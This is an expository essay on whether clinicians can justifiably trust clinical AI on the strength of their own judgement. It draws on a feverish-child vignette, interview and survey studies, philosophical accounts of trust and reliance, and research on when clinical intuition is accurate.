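# Trusting Clinical AI on the Strength of the Clinician's Own Judgement: What It Requires

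## What it means to trust clinical AI on one's own judgement

Clinical AI is software that has learned from data and gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion for a patient. The clinician, who may be a doctor, nurse or midwife, makes the decision. The anthropologist van Voorst notes in *Redefining intelligence* (2025) that guidelines for the ethical use of AI require a human to oversee the system and be able to depart from its advice. This requirement leaves open how the clinician is to know when to do so. Many clinicians say they trust the advice when it fits their own assessment of the patient and doubt it when something feels wrong. Whether that kind of trust is justified depends as much on the clinician as on the software.

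In an invented case, parents bring their two-year-old son to an out-of-hours clinic. He has had a fever since the morning. A nurse enters his age, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level. An AI trained on the records of earlier feverish children rates his risk of a serious bacterial infection as low. The doctor examines him and finds nothing to contradict the rating. He has no rash, moves his neck freely and is drinking. The doctor is still uneasy, but she cannot say why.

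Doctors acted on feelings they could not fully explain before clinical AI existed. The 2026 review *Experiences and service-uptake factors of receiving and providing care for meningitis* reports that general practitioners often rely on a child's overall appearance, or a change in behaviour, when they suspect serious illness. One GP in a 2003 study described making decisions "for reasons that you can't define". In this situation, the AI adds a second opinion that disagrees with the doctor's feeling and comes with a risk rating.

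### Trust, reliance and the single case

Trust here means the doctor's willingness to depend on the AI's advice. Reliance means letting that advice settle or change her decision. She may trust the software and still order a blood test for this boy, or distrust it and send him home because the waiting room is full. Researchers therefore have to measure the two separately. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did so in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which 68 professionals, 59 of them nurses, judged 21 short written cases. Philosophers dispute whether trust in software can be anything more than an expectation that it is reliable. Clinicians in primary care seem to have the practical sense in mind. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, they ask whether they can rely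 on the recommendation.

Trust is calibrated when its strength matches how reliable the system is. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows the AI in each case where it is right and keeps her own answer in each case where it is wrong. A clinician can have calibrated trust and still rely on the AI inappropriately. Suppose that of every 1,000 children whom the AI rates as low risk, 995 get better by themselves and five have a serious infection. A doctor who expects the rating to be right 99.5% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust, but if she sends all 1,000 home, she relies on the AI wrongly five times, and her calibration doesn't help those five children. If she instead investigated every child, she would catch the five infections but put 995 children who would have recovered without treatment through needles and hours in hospital.

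To rely on the AI appropriately, she has to tell the five children from the 995. The average cannot help her do this because it is the same for every child in the group. She needs something that differs from child to child, and her unease might work if such gut feelings are accurate often enough.

A doctor can also make the right decision when her trust in the software is badly calibrated. If she thinks all medical software is rubbish, she would overrule the rating for this boy, and she would be right if he turned out to have meningitis. One correct decision is therefore very little evidence that a clinician's way of trusting is sound.

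### Three things the doctor may go by

When the doctor says "I don't trust this", she could be reporting a reasoned assessment of the boy. In that case, she has counted his breaths, pressed a fingertip to see how fast the colour returns, asked about vaccinations, and combined the findings in steps she can state and a colleague can repeat. Evidence about the signs themselves and care in looking for them support such an assessment.

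Or she could be reporting an intuition about the boy, a judgement that came quickly and without steps she can state. Clinicians call it a gut feeling when it comes as alarm or as a reassuring sense that everything fits. Nobody can inspect the reasoning, so the support has to come from how often such feelings have proved right in doctors like her, with children like him. The 2025 study *Expert decision-making in clinicians* observed experts in urgent care deciding intuitively. It calls intuition the best strategy available to humans in that work, but says it does not deliver the best solutions.

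She could also be reporting a feeling about the AI. It may have missed a sick child last month, or been right all winter so that she has grown fond of it. That feeling is about the software rather than the boy, and only the software's record with patients like hers can support it.

The three can differ. In the boy's case, her assessment agrees with the AI, her gut feeling does not, and she may feel warmly about the AI. Support for one is not support for the others. Twenty years of seeing sick children may have made her very good at spotting them without teaching her anything about where a model built on another hospital's records goes wrong.

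### What clinicians say they do

Several research teams have asked clinicians how they decide whether to trust an AI's advice, and a few have watched them decide. These studies do not show how well clinicians can tell right advice from wrong, because that requires knowing which cases the AI got wrong, as experimenters do when they plant the errors themselves.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that gave clinicians a working AI model. In it, 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system thought aloud as they decided how to treat four patients from old records, all of whom had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, the model recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The team chose moments when the model's advice differed from what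 clinicians had most often done.

Seven of the 24 clinicians never let the AI influence them. Twelve adopted only part of its advice or changed the timing. For example, they might follow the advice on fluid but not on the drug, or agree with the drug but delay it for an hour or two. Three followed all of its advice when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were sure, and two accepted some part of it every time. The clinicians chose the AI's combination of treatments in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. They rated the AI as more useful when a chart showed the factors behind its advice, but they did not agree with it more often.

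The clinicians mostly judged the AI against what they already did. Eight expected it to repeat the treatment guidelines, and five, most of them experienced, measured it by their own practice. One doctor, advised to start a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." The doctor was judging the software by its advice on one patient. That judgement may have been sound, but nobody could tell, because the best treatment for these patients is unknown, and Sivaraman and colleagues point to some evidence in favour of giving vasopressors early.

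The same clinicians also had a better argument than habit. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs. Three wanted to know the patient's general appearance ("How ill do they look?"). The boy's doctor can defend her unease in the same way, because she has seen him and the software has only five numbers.

*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 Dutch heart specialists and 20 patients. It examines ARGUS, an AI that uses routine health records to rule out disease of the arteries that feed the heart. The researchers write that trust in ARGUS depends on how well its output aligns with clinicians' intuitions and judgements and with patients' experience of being ill. They add that it also depends on good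 personal experience with the system and on whether colleagues use it. One specialist would always overrule the system "if you have a gut feeling or sense that something's not right".

The counts give that remark only limited support. Ten of the 11 specialists named validity, meaning proof that the algorithm performs well, as a condition of trust. Five wanted a professional to check every result and be able to override it. Only two said that intuition entitles a doctor to overrule the algorithm. Two patients said that their trust would follow from agreement with their own intuitions. The paper's discussion mentions specialists who said something similar but doesn't give their number. The interviews date from 2020 and 2021, and the interviewees spoke as future users, so they were predicting their own behaviour.

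Drogt and colleagues still see a danger in this pattern. People tend to believe what confirms their existing views, and a clinician's view may rest on a prejudice. A cardiologist who thinks of heart disease as a man's illness will find a low-risk rating for a woman plausible, and both the rating and the cardiologist may be wrong. Five of the specialists also doubted that they would have time for the tool and expected to open it only when they were uncertain, so they would not see a rating that contradicted a confident but mistaken judgement.

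The case most similar to that of the boy's doctor is a dermatologist whom van Voorst sat beside during fieldwork in a Dutch hospital. He used an algorithm that scored photographs of moles for skin cancer. It seldom missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. When a high score came up in red, he zoomed in on the picture and said, "There's something off here." He wanted to see the patient in person before going further, though he did not know exactly why. A younger colleague explained her own practice by saying only, "You just know."

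He doubted an alarm, whereas the boy's doctor doubts an all-clear. It is also hard to tell whether his doubt was an intuition about the patient or a feeling about the AI. Something in the photograph may have troubled him. But dermatologists there knew from pilot studies that the algorithm gave many false alarms, so seeing a red number may have been enough to make him doubt it. An observer couldn't tell which it was, and he might not have been able to either.

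Other clinicians put understanding an AI's output ahead of its fit with their own judgement. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff at one health system in Atlanta and interviewed 11, using mock alerts and hypothetical cases. Of the 57, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues think this gap suggests that trust depends more on transparency than on assumed reliability. The gap is weak support for that conclusion, because the two statements measure different things and 35 of the respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Fit still mattered to respondents, 84% of whom rated alignment with clinical judgement as important for adopting a system. An emergency physician's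 rule was "trust, but verify", and a nurse who "only" half trusted AI still worked through the reasoning herself.

In the same survey, trust fell as patients got sicker. Three quarters of respondents would trust AI advice for a stable patient on the ward. The figure was 47% for a deteriorating patient, and 44% both for critically ill patients and for emergency patients not yet diagnosed, such as the feverish boy. The respondents may have thought that AI performs worse with such patients. They may equally have wanted more certainty before relying on anything when a mistake could kill, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. But when the interviewers took five of the clinicians through a case of septic shock, those five were sceptical of AI for the routine first steps and more receptive as the decisions grew harder.

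Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about OxSys, an AI then still in development that estimates the risk to a baby during labour from its heartbeat and other clinical facts. The clinicians wanted stronger grounds for trust than the AI's agreement with their own impressions. They wanted to know how often it catches a baby short of oxygen, which women the developers had tested it on and where it fails, and they wanted to go through that evidence themselves. Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that these clinicians seek to trust *that* the system works, rather than to trust *in* it as one trusts a person, but leave open how well clinicians can judge an AI's accuracy. One midwife still valued noticing something slightly different about a woman and "acting on your instinct",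 which she did not think anyone could quantify.

Some clinicians base their trust in AI on something other than their own judgement. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and allied professionals between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. Some had worked with AI or similar tools, and others were mainly imagining it. A senior cardiologist wanted the AI shown to work on the hospital's own patients first. A senior nurse would trust it if the hospital declared it safe, because she could not evaluate an algorithm herself. In the 2025 interview study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, British professionals similarly did not feel that they fully understood AI, and they expected regulation to keep the tools safe. Relying on a hospital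 or regulator can be perfectly reasonable, but it gives the nurse no means of spotting the patient for whom an approved system is wrong.

A doctor in his second year of emergency medicine told the Jordanian team that AI advice would be reassuring, "like having a silent supervisor". Seventeen of the 22 interviewees worried about AI errors that sound confident, and one of them, a surgeon, feared that junior doctors would not feel able to question such answers. The clinicians who most welcome the advice may therefore be those with the least experience to check it against. Senior clinicians face difficulties too. The cardiologist imagined having to explain why he had overruled the AI if a bad outcome followed. He would still be responsible if he followed the AI's advice and it was wrong.

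Van Voorst found the limiting case in an Estonian laboratory, where an AI searched blood samples for patterns behind rare diseases. The staff described themselves as its overseers, but she never saw any of them question a result. The head of the department told her, "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" She does not claim that it made any. But no human had ever done that work, or could have, so unlike the dermatologist, who could look at the mole, the staff had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

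### What the check needs

The doctor's unease can protect the feverish boy only if seven conditions hold. Her intuition must pick out seriously ill children better than chance. When it contradicts the AI, she needs a sound way to weigh the two, since either may be the better guide to this child. She must form her view of him without being influenced by the AI's rating, and she must be prone to different mistakes than the AI. Her trust in the software should depend on its reliability, not on the fluency of its explanations or the reputation of the hospital that bought it. She has to notice that something is wrong, even late in a shift with a low-risk label in front of her. She must keep the skill behind her unease in practice while software takes over more of the work that built it. And she must be free to overrule the AI, with the time and standing to keep the boy in for a few more hours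 because of a feeling she cannot explain.

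## Whether a clinician can trust an AI system or only rely on it

The doctor in the out-of-hours clinic may say that she trusts the fever software, or that she doesn't. Some philosophers think both remarks are confused, because trust holds only between people and she can only rely on software, as she relies on a thermometer. Others defend her way of talking. The dispute is partly about the word "trust", but it also concerns how closely she should check the software, who owes her an answer when it is wrong, and how she should interpret her own feeling of confidence, which is a large part of trust according to one well-known theory.

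### Reliance and goodwill

In a 1986 article, the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another person's good will. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) explains the idea with two invented cases. A thief plans to burgle a house next Monday because he has watched its owner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month. He relies on her to keep to her routine, but nobody would say that he trusts her. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to his GP of 15 years, confident that she will find some way to ease the pain. He both relies on her and trusts her. For Baier, the difference is that Brendan depends on the GP's good will towards him, while the thief depends only on the homeowner's habit. Brendan could therefore feel betrayed if the GP didn't care enough to help him, whereas the thief would only be frustrated if the homeowner stayed in.

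People can decide to rely on something, but they cannot simply decide to trust it. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou et al., 2022) cites Baier's remark that "Trust me!" is an invitation most of us cannot accept at will. A hospital can instruct a nurse to act on an AI's alerts but not to trust them, and she can obey while thinking them worthless.

Karen Jones gave feeling a larger place in her 1996 article, which treats trust as an affective attitude, an emotional stance and not merely a belief. On her account, you trust someone when you feel optimistic about their goodwill and confidently expect them to respond to the thought that you are counting on them. A consultant at home may pick up the phone at three in the morning because she knows a junior doctor is counting on her. The fever software produces the same rating whether or not anyone is counting on it. If Jones is right, the junior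 doctor's warm confidence in the consultant is part of his trust, and without it he would only be relying on her.

### The case against trusting an AI

Hatherley applies these accounts to AI. He argues that trusting someone requires not only expecting them to perform, but also either confidence in their motives or a judgement that they ought to do what one is counting on them to do. A clinical AI has no motives, so it cannot wish a patient well, and it cannot bear an obligation. If it missed a fatal illness, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, because blaming the software would make no sense. Hatherley concludes that clinicians and patients can rely on an AI, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot properly trust it.

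Hatherley's claims about AI are hard to dispute when the AI turns five measurements into a risk rating, but his view of trust is easier to question. He takes it from accounts of trust between persons and expressly leaves aside trust in institutions. Yet people speak of trusting a hospital, which has no feelings towards them, though its staff can take responsibility. If that counts as trust, Hatherley has shown only that an AI is unfit for the kind of trust Brendan has in his GP.

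His argument also allows that people can trust an AI by mistake. Ryan, another sceptic, quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that deceivers can attract trust (*In AI We Trust*, 2020). A nurse may come to feel about a system as she does about a dependable colleague. She would then have the optimism Jones describes, but about something with no goodwill.

The argument also doesn't give clinicians a reason to use AI less. Hatherley thinks that if AI came to outperform clinicians, they would have to defer to it, often against their own intuitions. He worries that patients would then depend on something that cannot care about them when important decisions are made.

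Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, agree that trust is reliance plus something more, and they look for that extra element in how trust comes about. A patient judges whether a doctor is competent and willing to act for him. He can ask for her reasons, hear about the alternatives and object. An AI just presents its result, and nobody can argue with it. A patient also continues to trust a doctor while he asks nothing of her, but he relies on a tool only while he uses it. Buhr and colleagues conclude that the attitudes involved in trust do not apply to an AI, although a doctor's use of one in a particular setting can deserve trust.

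The claim that nobody can argue with an AI is the weakest part of the argument, because one of the paper's own examples is a psychotherapy chatbot, which a patient could argue with for as long as he liked. One could reply that the chatbot is still not willing to do anything for him, but that reply relies on Baier's argument about goodwill again.

They also describe a "reliability gap", which arises when a system is so opaque that neither doctor nor patient can check how well it performs. The patient then relies on the AI because he trusts the doctor, and she ends up vouching for something she cannot assess.

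These sceptics think the doctor's good feeling about the fever software is neither part of trusting the software nor evidence that it works. It may be part of her ordinary trust in the colleagues who chose it.

### Trust as checking less

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that Hatherley's conclusion follows only if trust must be between humans. On their account, a clinician trusts an AI when she relies on it with little monitoring. Suppose the doctor at the clinic spends a winter checking what happened to the children the software rated as low risk. By spring she has a settled view of how often it goes wrong and with which children, so she stops checking. She relied on the software all along, but she began to trust it only when she stopped checking.

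Ferrario and colleagues call this basic form simple trust. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, describe it as a willingness to rely on the system without necessarily assessing it. Ferrario and colleagues add reflective trust, in which the clinician assesses the system's reliability before handing over a decision, and paradigmatic trust, in which she no longer assesses it because experience has confirmed her earlier assessment. By spring, the doctor has reached paradigmatic trust.

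Their account implies, oddly, that clinicians who say they trust an AI's advice when it fits their own assessment of the patient rely on the AI without trusting it. They have to assess the patient themselves each time to find out whether the advice fits, and that is monitoring. Starke and Ienca make a similar point about a user who compares every recommendation with the current guidelines. She keeps the power of judgement for herself, so she does not trust the system in their sense.

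The doctor may also learn less from one winter than she thinks. Suppose the software rates 200 of her patients as low risk, and five in every 1,000 such ratings are wrong. She should expect one missed infection. If the error rate were twice as high, she would still have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none. She might also never hear about a child whose parents took him to another hospital. When errors are this rare, a clinician's own experience cannot show her that a system is safe to leave unchecked, so she needs results from many clinics.

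A clinician's feeling of ease with an AI system could be part of simple trust if it makes her willing to rely on the system without checking, but it would not show that she was right to stop checking.

### Trust as handing over a question

Philip Nickel gives trust more moral content. As Starke and Ienca summarise his view, to trust a medical AI is to give it discretionary authority, which means leaving it to answer a medical question such as a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. The clinician does this because she predicts that the system will do the job well and because, given its purpose, it ought to. This kind of "ought" does not require goodwill. A kitchen scale that reads 100 grams short is not working as it should, even though it has no intentions. The moral obligation falls on the people who developed and installed the AI and invited clinicians to depend on it.

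A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the doctor relies on the software and trusts the people behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Nickel himself leaves open whether trust in an AI is really trust in people.

Nickel's account is more useful for the limits it sets. He wants clinicians to ask which question they are handing over, whether they have good reasons for doing so, and whether the authority stays within its proper scope. The doctor might let the fever software settle how often children with the boy's five measurements have a serious infection. Whether this boy should go home is a wider question, and the software has no data on how he looks to her. On Nickel's account, she can trust the software about the infection rate and still overrule it about sending him home without contradicting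 herself. Her trust rests on her expectations and her grounds for them. She may also feel confident, but the account does not require that feeling or count it as a ground.

In *Intentional machines*, Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2022) offer another defence of trust in AI. They argue that an AI has intentions of a sort, because its developers built theirs into it, and that a clinician should therefore consider whether those intentions are compatible with her own, as well as whether the AI is reliable and competent at the task. Considering intentions is sensible if, for example, a tool's developer mainly wanted to reduce admissions. But a developer can care a great deal about sick children and still build a poor model, so the clinician still needs evidence that the model is accurate.

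### What a good record can justify

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma focus more on when a clinician is justified in believing an AI's output. Their view, computational reliabilism, starts from the idea that a belief can be justified by coming from a process that usually gives true results, even if the believer cannot see how the process works. Most people believe their memories on this basis. An AI system can be reliable in this way even if nobody can follow how it gets from a patient's data to its output. So a clinician who has good grounds for thinking the system reliable can be justified in believing its output about a patient.

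Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of grounds: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Verification and validation means checking that the developers implemented the model correctly and that its results match what happens to real patients. For the fever software, researchers could follow up children after their visits, repeat the follow-up in another region, look at how the software has performed in clinics that already use it, and ask paediatricians whether its ratings make medical sense.

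Buhr and colleagues drop expert knowledge from the list because they think it concerns the system's users rather than the system itself. They apply the other three criteria to invented cases based on real kinds of software. A system that marks suspicious areas of skin meets all three, since the dermatologist can examine the same mole and compare the system's past results. A system that predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease does less well, because nobody can confirm its predictions for years. The psychotherapy chatbot does worst, because its success with one patient is a poor guide to the next and a doctor can judge only whether its replies are plausible. The fever software is much easier to check than the chatbot, because a serious infection usually becomes apparent within days.

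A good record across a group of children does not show how the software performs with those it rates as low risk but who make an experienced doctor uneasy. These children may be as safe as others with the same rating or in much more danger. To find out, researchers would have to record the doctors' unease before anyone knew how the children fared, which ordinary validation does not do.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, thinks many arguments about trust are really about whether clinicians are justified in using an opaque but accurate system. He contrasts two answers. On the Validation View, they are justified if the AI has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. Supporters of this view point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody has established. On the Explanation View, the clinician also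 needs an explanation of why the AI produced a particular output.

Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that clinician and patient make together. He borrows an example in which an opaque AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate but not why it ranks this treatment above the others, so the doctor cannot help her weigh that option. Holm accepts that validation alone may be enough for some other medical decisions. His objection is compatible with Durán and Jongsma's main claim, because the doctor can be justified in believing the AI and still be unable to advise her patient properly.

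### Whether a feeling of trust is evidence

Jones makes feeling part of trust, but a doctor's feeling of trust in the software is not a reason to think it accurate, just as fear of a spider is not a reason to think it venomous. Her theory describes the doctor's state, while the accuracy of the rating depends on whether the boy has an infection. The optimism in her theory also concerns goodwill, which does not guarantee a correct diagnosis even from a person, since Brendan's GP may wish him well and still misread his scan.

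A feeling can be evidence if it comes more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Of the 1,000 children whom the software rates as low risk, five are rated wrongly. Suppose the doctor feels at ease with 796 of the 995 correct ratings and four of the five wrong ones. Of the 800 children she feels at ease about, four, or 0.5%, have a serious infection. The rate is the same among all 1,000, so her ease is not evidence that a rating is correct.

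Now suppose she feels at ease with the same 796 but with only one of the five. She is uneasy about the other 203 children, and four of those, about 2%, have a serious infection. That is four times the average rate and a good reason to look at all 203 again. These figures are invented. A general fondness for the software could not produce such a difference, because it would be the same for every child.

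### Trusting a good system for a bad reason

Starke and Ienca approach trust through the ways it can go wrong. A person can trust or distrust a system, the system may or may not deserve trust, and the person's reasons may be good or bad. Of the eight combinations, they accept only trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, in both cases for good reasons.

Starke and Ienca object that a person who trusts a good system for a bad reason will probably trust a bad system for the same reason, possibly with terrible results. The objection holds even though someone who relies on a well-tested AI merely because it is convenient gets the same advice as someone who has studied the trials. It applies equally to a doctor who trusts the fever software because it gives her a good feeling.

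Two of Starke and Ienca's cases are close to what clinicians describe when they use their own judgement to assess an AI. In one, a user trusts a dangerous system because a single recommendation happens to agree with human judgement. Starke and Ienca mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that suggested overly aggressive treatments for cancer patients. They call the agreement a good reason and the resulting trust a fallacy. These descriptions can both be right only if the agreement supports following that one recommendation but not depending on the system next time.

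In the reverse case, a well-tested system gives one piece of dangerous advice and the user stops trusting it altogether. Starke and Ienca think that rejecting the advice may well help in that instance, but that disregarding the system from then on would do harm overall. The intensive-care doctor who lost faith in the sepsis AI over a single patient may have made this mistake, if the system was good.

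### One system under each account

Suppose the fever software is opaque and a large trial in clinics like this one has confirmed that 995 of every 1,000 low ratings are right. Under any of these accounts, the doctor can give the rating weight. Hatherley would say that she relies on the software. Ferrario and colleagues would say that she trusts it once she stops monitoring it, and Nickel would say that she trusts it with the question she has handed over. If she does the same things for the same reasons in each case, the accounts describe the same behaviour in different terms.

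Some writers have tried to settle the question by distinguishing kinds of trust. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) separates trust among humans from trust between humans and AI, but treats reliance and vulnerability as common to both. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) reports Alvarado's view that AI should receive, at most, the kind of trust owed to a source of information. The midwives and obstetricians whom Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed wanted what the researchers call epistemic reliance, which means accepting something as true because of its source. Hatherley could accept any of these attitudes towards a reliable system, provided that nobody confused them with the trust Brendan has in his GP.

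The wording matters to anyone who measures trust. *Between map and maze* (2026), a review of 82 publications on healthcare AI, found 12 that treat trust as a belief or confidence in the system and 19 that treat it as an attitude, a willingness to trust. A nurse may believe that the fever software is accurate and still be unwilling to depend on it for a child who looks ill. A questionnaire about belief would record her as trusting the software, but one about willingness would not.

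The accounts do differ over what the doctor should do. Trust as Ferrario and colleagues define it lets her save time by checking less, since a second look seldom finds anything that matters. But if she then stops examining each child with an open mind, she loses her chance of spotting the few whom the software gets wrong. Their account does not require her to stop, but it gives a doctor who wants to catch the software's errors case by case a reason not to trust it fully, however good its record.

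She also has to decide what to tell the boy's parents. On the Validation View, she can tell them the rating is low and explain how well the software did in the trial. Holm would want her to be able to explain the rating as well, if the parents are to share in deciding whether the boy stays for a blood test. Buhr and colleagues draw attention to the position of the parents, who cannot assess the software and so will believe the rating because they trust her. She would be wise to tell them how much of her reassurance comes from examining their son and how much from software whose workings she does not understand.

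If the software is wrong, Hatherley and Nickel both look for people to hold responsible, but Nickel adds a duty owed to the doctor herself. Suppose the developers tested the software only on schoolchildren and then sold it for use with toddlers. They would have invited the doctor to hand over a question that their product was not fit to answer, and on Nickel's account she would have a complaint against them even if her patient came to no harm.

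## When a clinician's intuition is accurate

Psychologists know a good deal about how people acquire accurate intuitions and in what kinds of work they don't. Several research teams have also tested gut feelings like the doctor's unease about the feverish boy, by recording them at the consultation and then finding out what happened to the patient.

### How intuition forms

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test turns positive. When researchers asked a group of them how, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers then asked about particular babies the nurses remembered and compiled a list of signs from their accounts. Some of the signs had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Kahneman and Klein (2009) give this as an example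 of skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and report that nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which were then included in a training programme for newcomers.

Kahneman and Klein explain such skill with a definition from Herbert Simon, who studied how chess masters think. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A small child does the same when she tells a dog from a cat without being able to explain the difference. To learn which signs go with infection, the nurse had to watch many babies and find out which of them were infected, but she never had to put the signs into words.

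In *Diagnosing intuition*, Lanzirotti (2025) objects to the common picture of clinical intuition as an irrational bodily hunch. She starts from Hubert Dreyfus's account of skill, in which novices follow rules whatever the situation and experts, after long practice, simply do what normally works. But she thinks Dreyfus separates skilled practice too sharply from conceptual thought. She draws on Edmund Husserl's idea that people can grasp relations and structures as directly as colours and shapes, and on Martin Heidegger's idea that language, habits and culture already shape what a person perceives. On this view, a doctor sees that a boy is ill without having to infer it from his pale face and quiet voice, because her medical knowledge is part of how she perceives him.

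Lanzirotti's main clinical example is the "praecox feeling", a sense of strangeness that some psychiatrists report when they meet a patient with schizophrenia. Her account explains how a gut feeling like this can contain knowledge, but not which feelings do. If culture and habit shape what a psychiatrist perceives, they could also make a healthy person from an unfamiliar background seem strange, and that impression would be just as immediate and structured.

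### Where experience teaches and where it misleads

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. But they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, meaning signs that go with the outcome often enough to be worth learning, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under such conditions.

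Clinical tasks differ a great deal in the cues and feedback they provide. The neonatal nurse has good cues and feedback, because infection changes a baby early and the blood test soon shows whether she was right. A dermatologist gets a laboratory report on every mole he removes but may hear nothing more about those he leaves alone. A GP who sees feverish children has real cues, such as their colour, breathing and alertness, but poor feedback, because most of the children recover whatever she does and she may not hear about the others. Psychotherapists who make long-term predictions are worse off still. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on such judgements as delayed, sparse and ambiguous.

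The same clinician can therefore be an expert at one task and little better than a beginner at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. They cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau listed doctors and nurses both among the occupations where he found real expertise and among those where experienced people performed poorly.

Clinicians can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. When they developed typhoid, he had reason to think he was good at diagnosis. A milder version can happen in any doctor's surgery. A doctor feels that a child with a virus needs antibiotics and prescribes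 them. The child gets better, as he would have without them, and the doctor's feeling seems to have been right.

A clinician can't rely on how strong her intuition feels, either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. He and Klein conclude that people can't tell a correct intuition from a faulty one by how it feels. Confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, so weak evidence that all points the same way can make people very confident.

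### Meehl's case for formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes they forecast ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

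Later evidence has mostly supported Meehl, though less one-sidedly. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that, of 136 studies, 63 favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and eight favoured the clinician. The formulas did especially well at predicting suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric stays, and at diagnosing throat infections, which is much closer to a GP's daily work.

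An experiment by Lewis Goldberg, published in 1970, suggests that much of the advantage formulas have over clinicians comes from consistency. He gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and asked them to judge who was psychotic and who was neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out how much weight they had given each of the test's 11 scales and turned the weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula contained no knowledge that its clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas a person may judge the same facts differently the second time.

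Kahneman and Klein don't take these results as proof that clinicians are incompetent. Most of the tasks in the review by Grove and colleagues had weak or complex cues, which people find hard to detect and harder to use consistently. People usually find a strong, simple cue if they get enough practice and quick feedback. A task is also hard when the outcome is rare. Kahneman and Klein would leave the approval of personal loans to formulas, partly because so few borrowers default. Very few feverish children have a serious infection, so by the same reasoning it is hard for a doctor to identify them by intuition, even though Kahneman and Klein regard medicine as a fairly regular environment overall.

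Meehl himself described an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula, because the broken leg is certain, almost rules out the trip, and is so rare that nobody built it into the equation. A similar case could arise with the fever software if the boy's mother mentioned that surgeons had removed his spleen last year. Children without a spleen are at much higher risk from some bacterial infections, so the doctor should disregard a low rating based on five measurements.

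Her unexplained unease may draw on something the software has no data on, such as the boy's appearance, but it is neither certain nor decisive. A clinician who treats every misgiving as if it were both will overrule a good formula far too often.

Kuncel (2013) notes that, according to earlier reviews, people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. A clinician's impression could therefore be valuable as one piece of evidence, even where her final judgement is less accurate than a formula's.

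### What GPs mean by alarm and reassurance

To test gut feelings, researchers first had to establish what doctors meant by them. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues, 2009) reports on four group discussions with 28 Dutch GPs. The moderator avoided the phrase "gut feelings", but every group soon brought it up. The GPs described a sense of alarm and a sense of reassurance. A doctor with a sense of alarm feels that something is wrong without objective grounds, is uneasy about how the illness may develop, and feels the need to act to prevent harm. Some GPs felt it physically, in the stomach or as a faster heartbeat. A doctor with a sense of reassurance is sure how things will go and what to do, even without a diagnosis.

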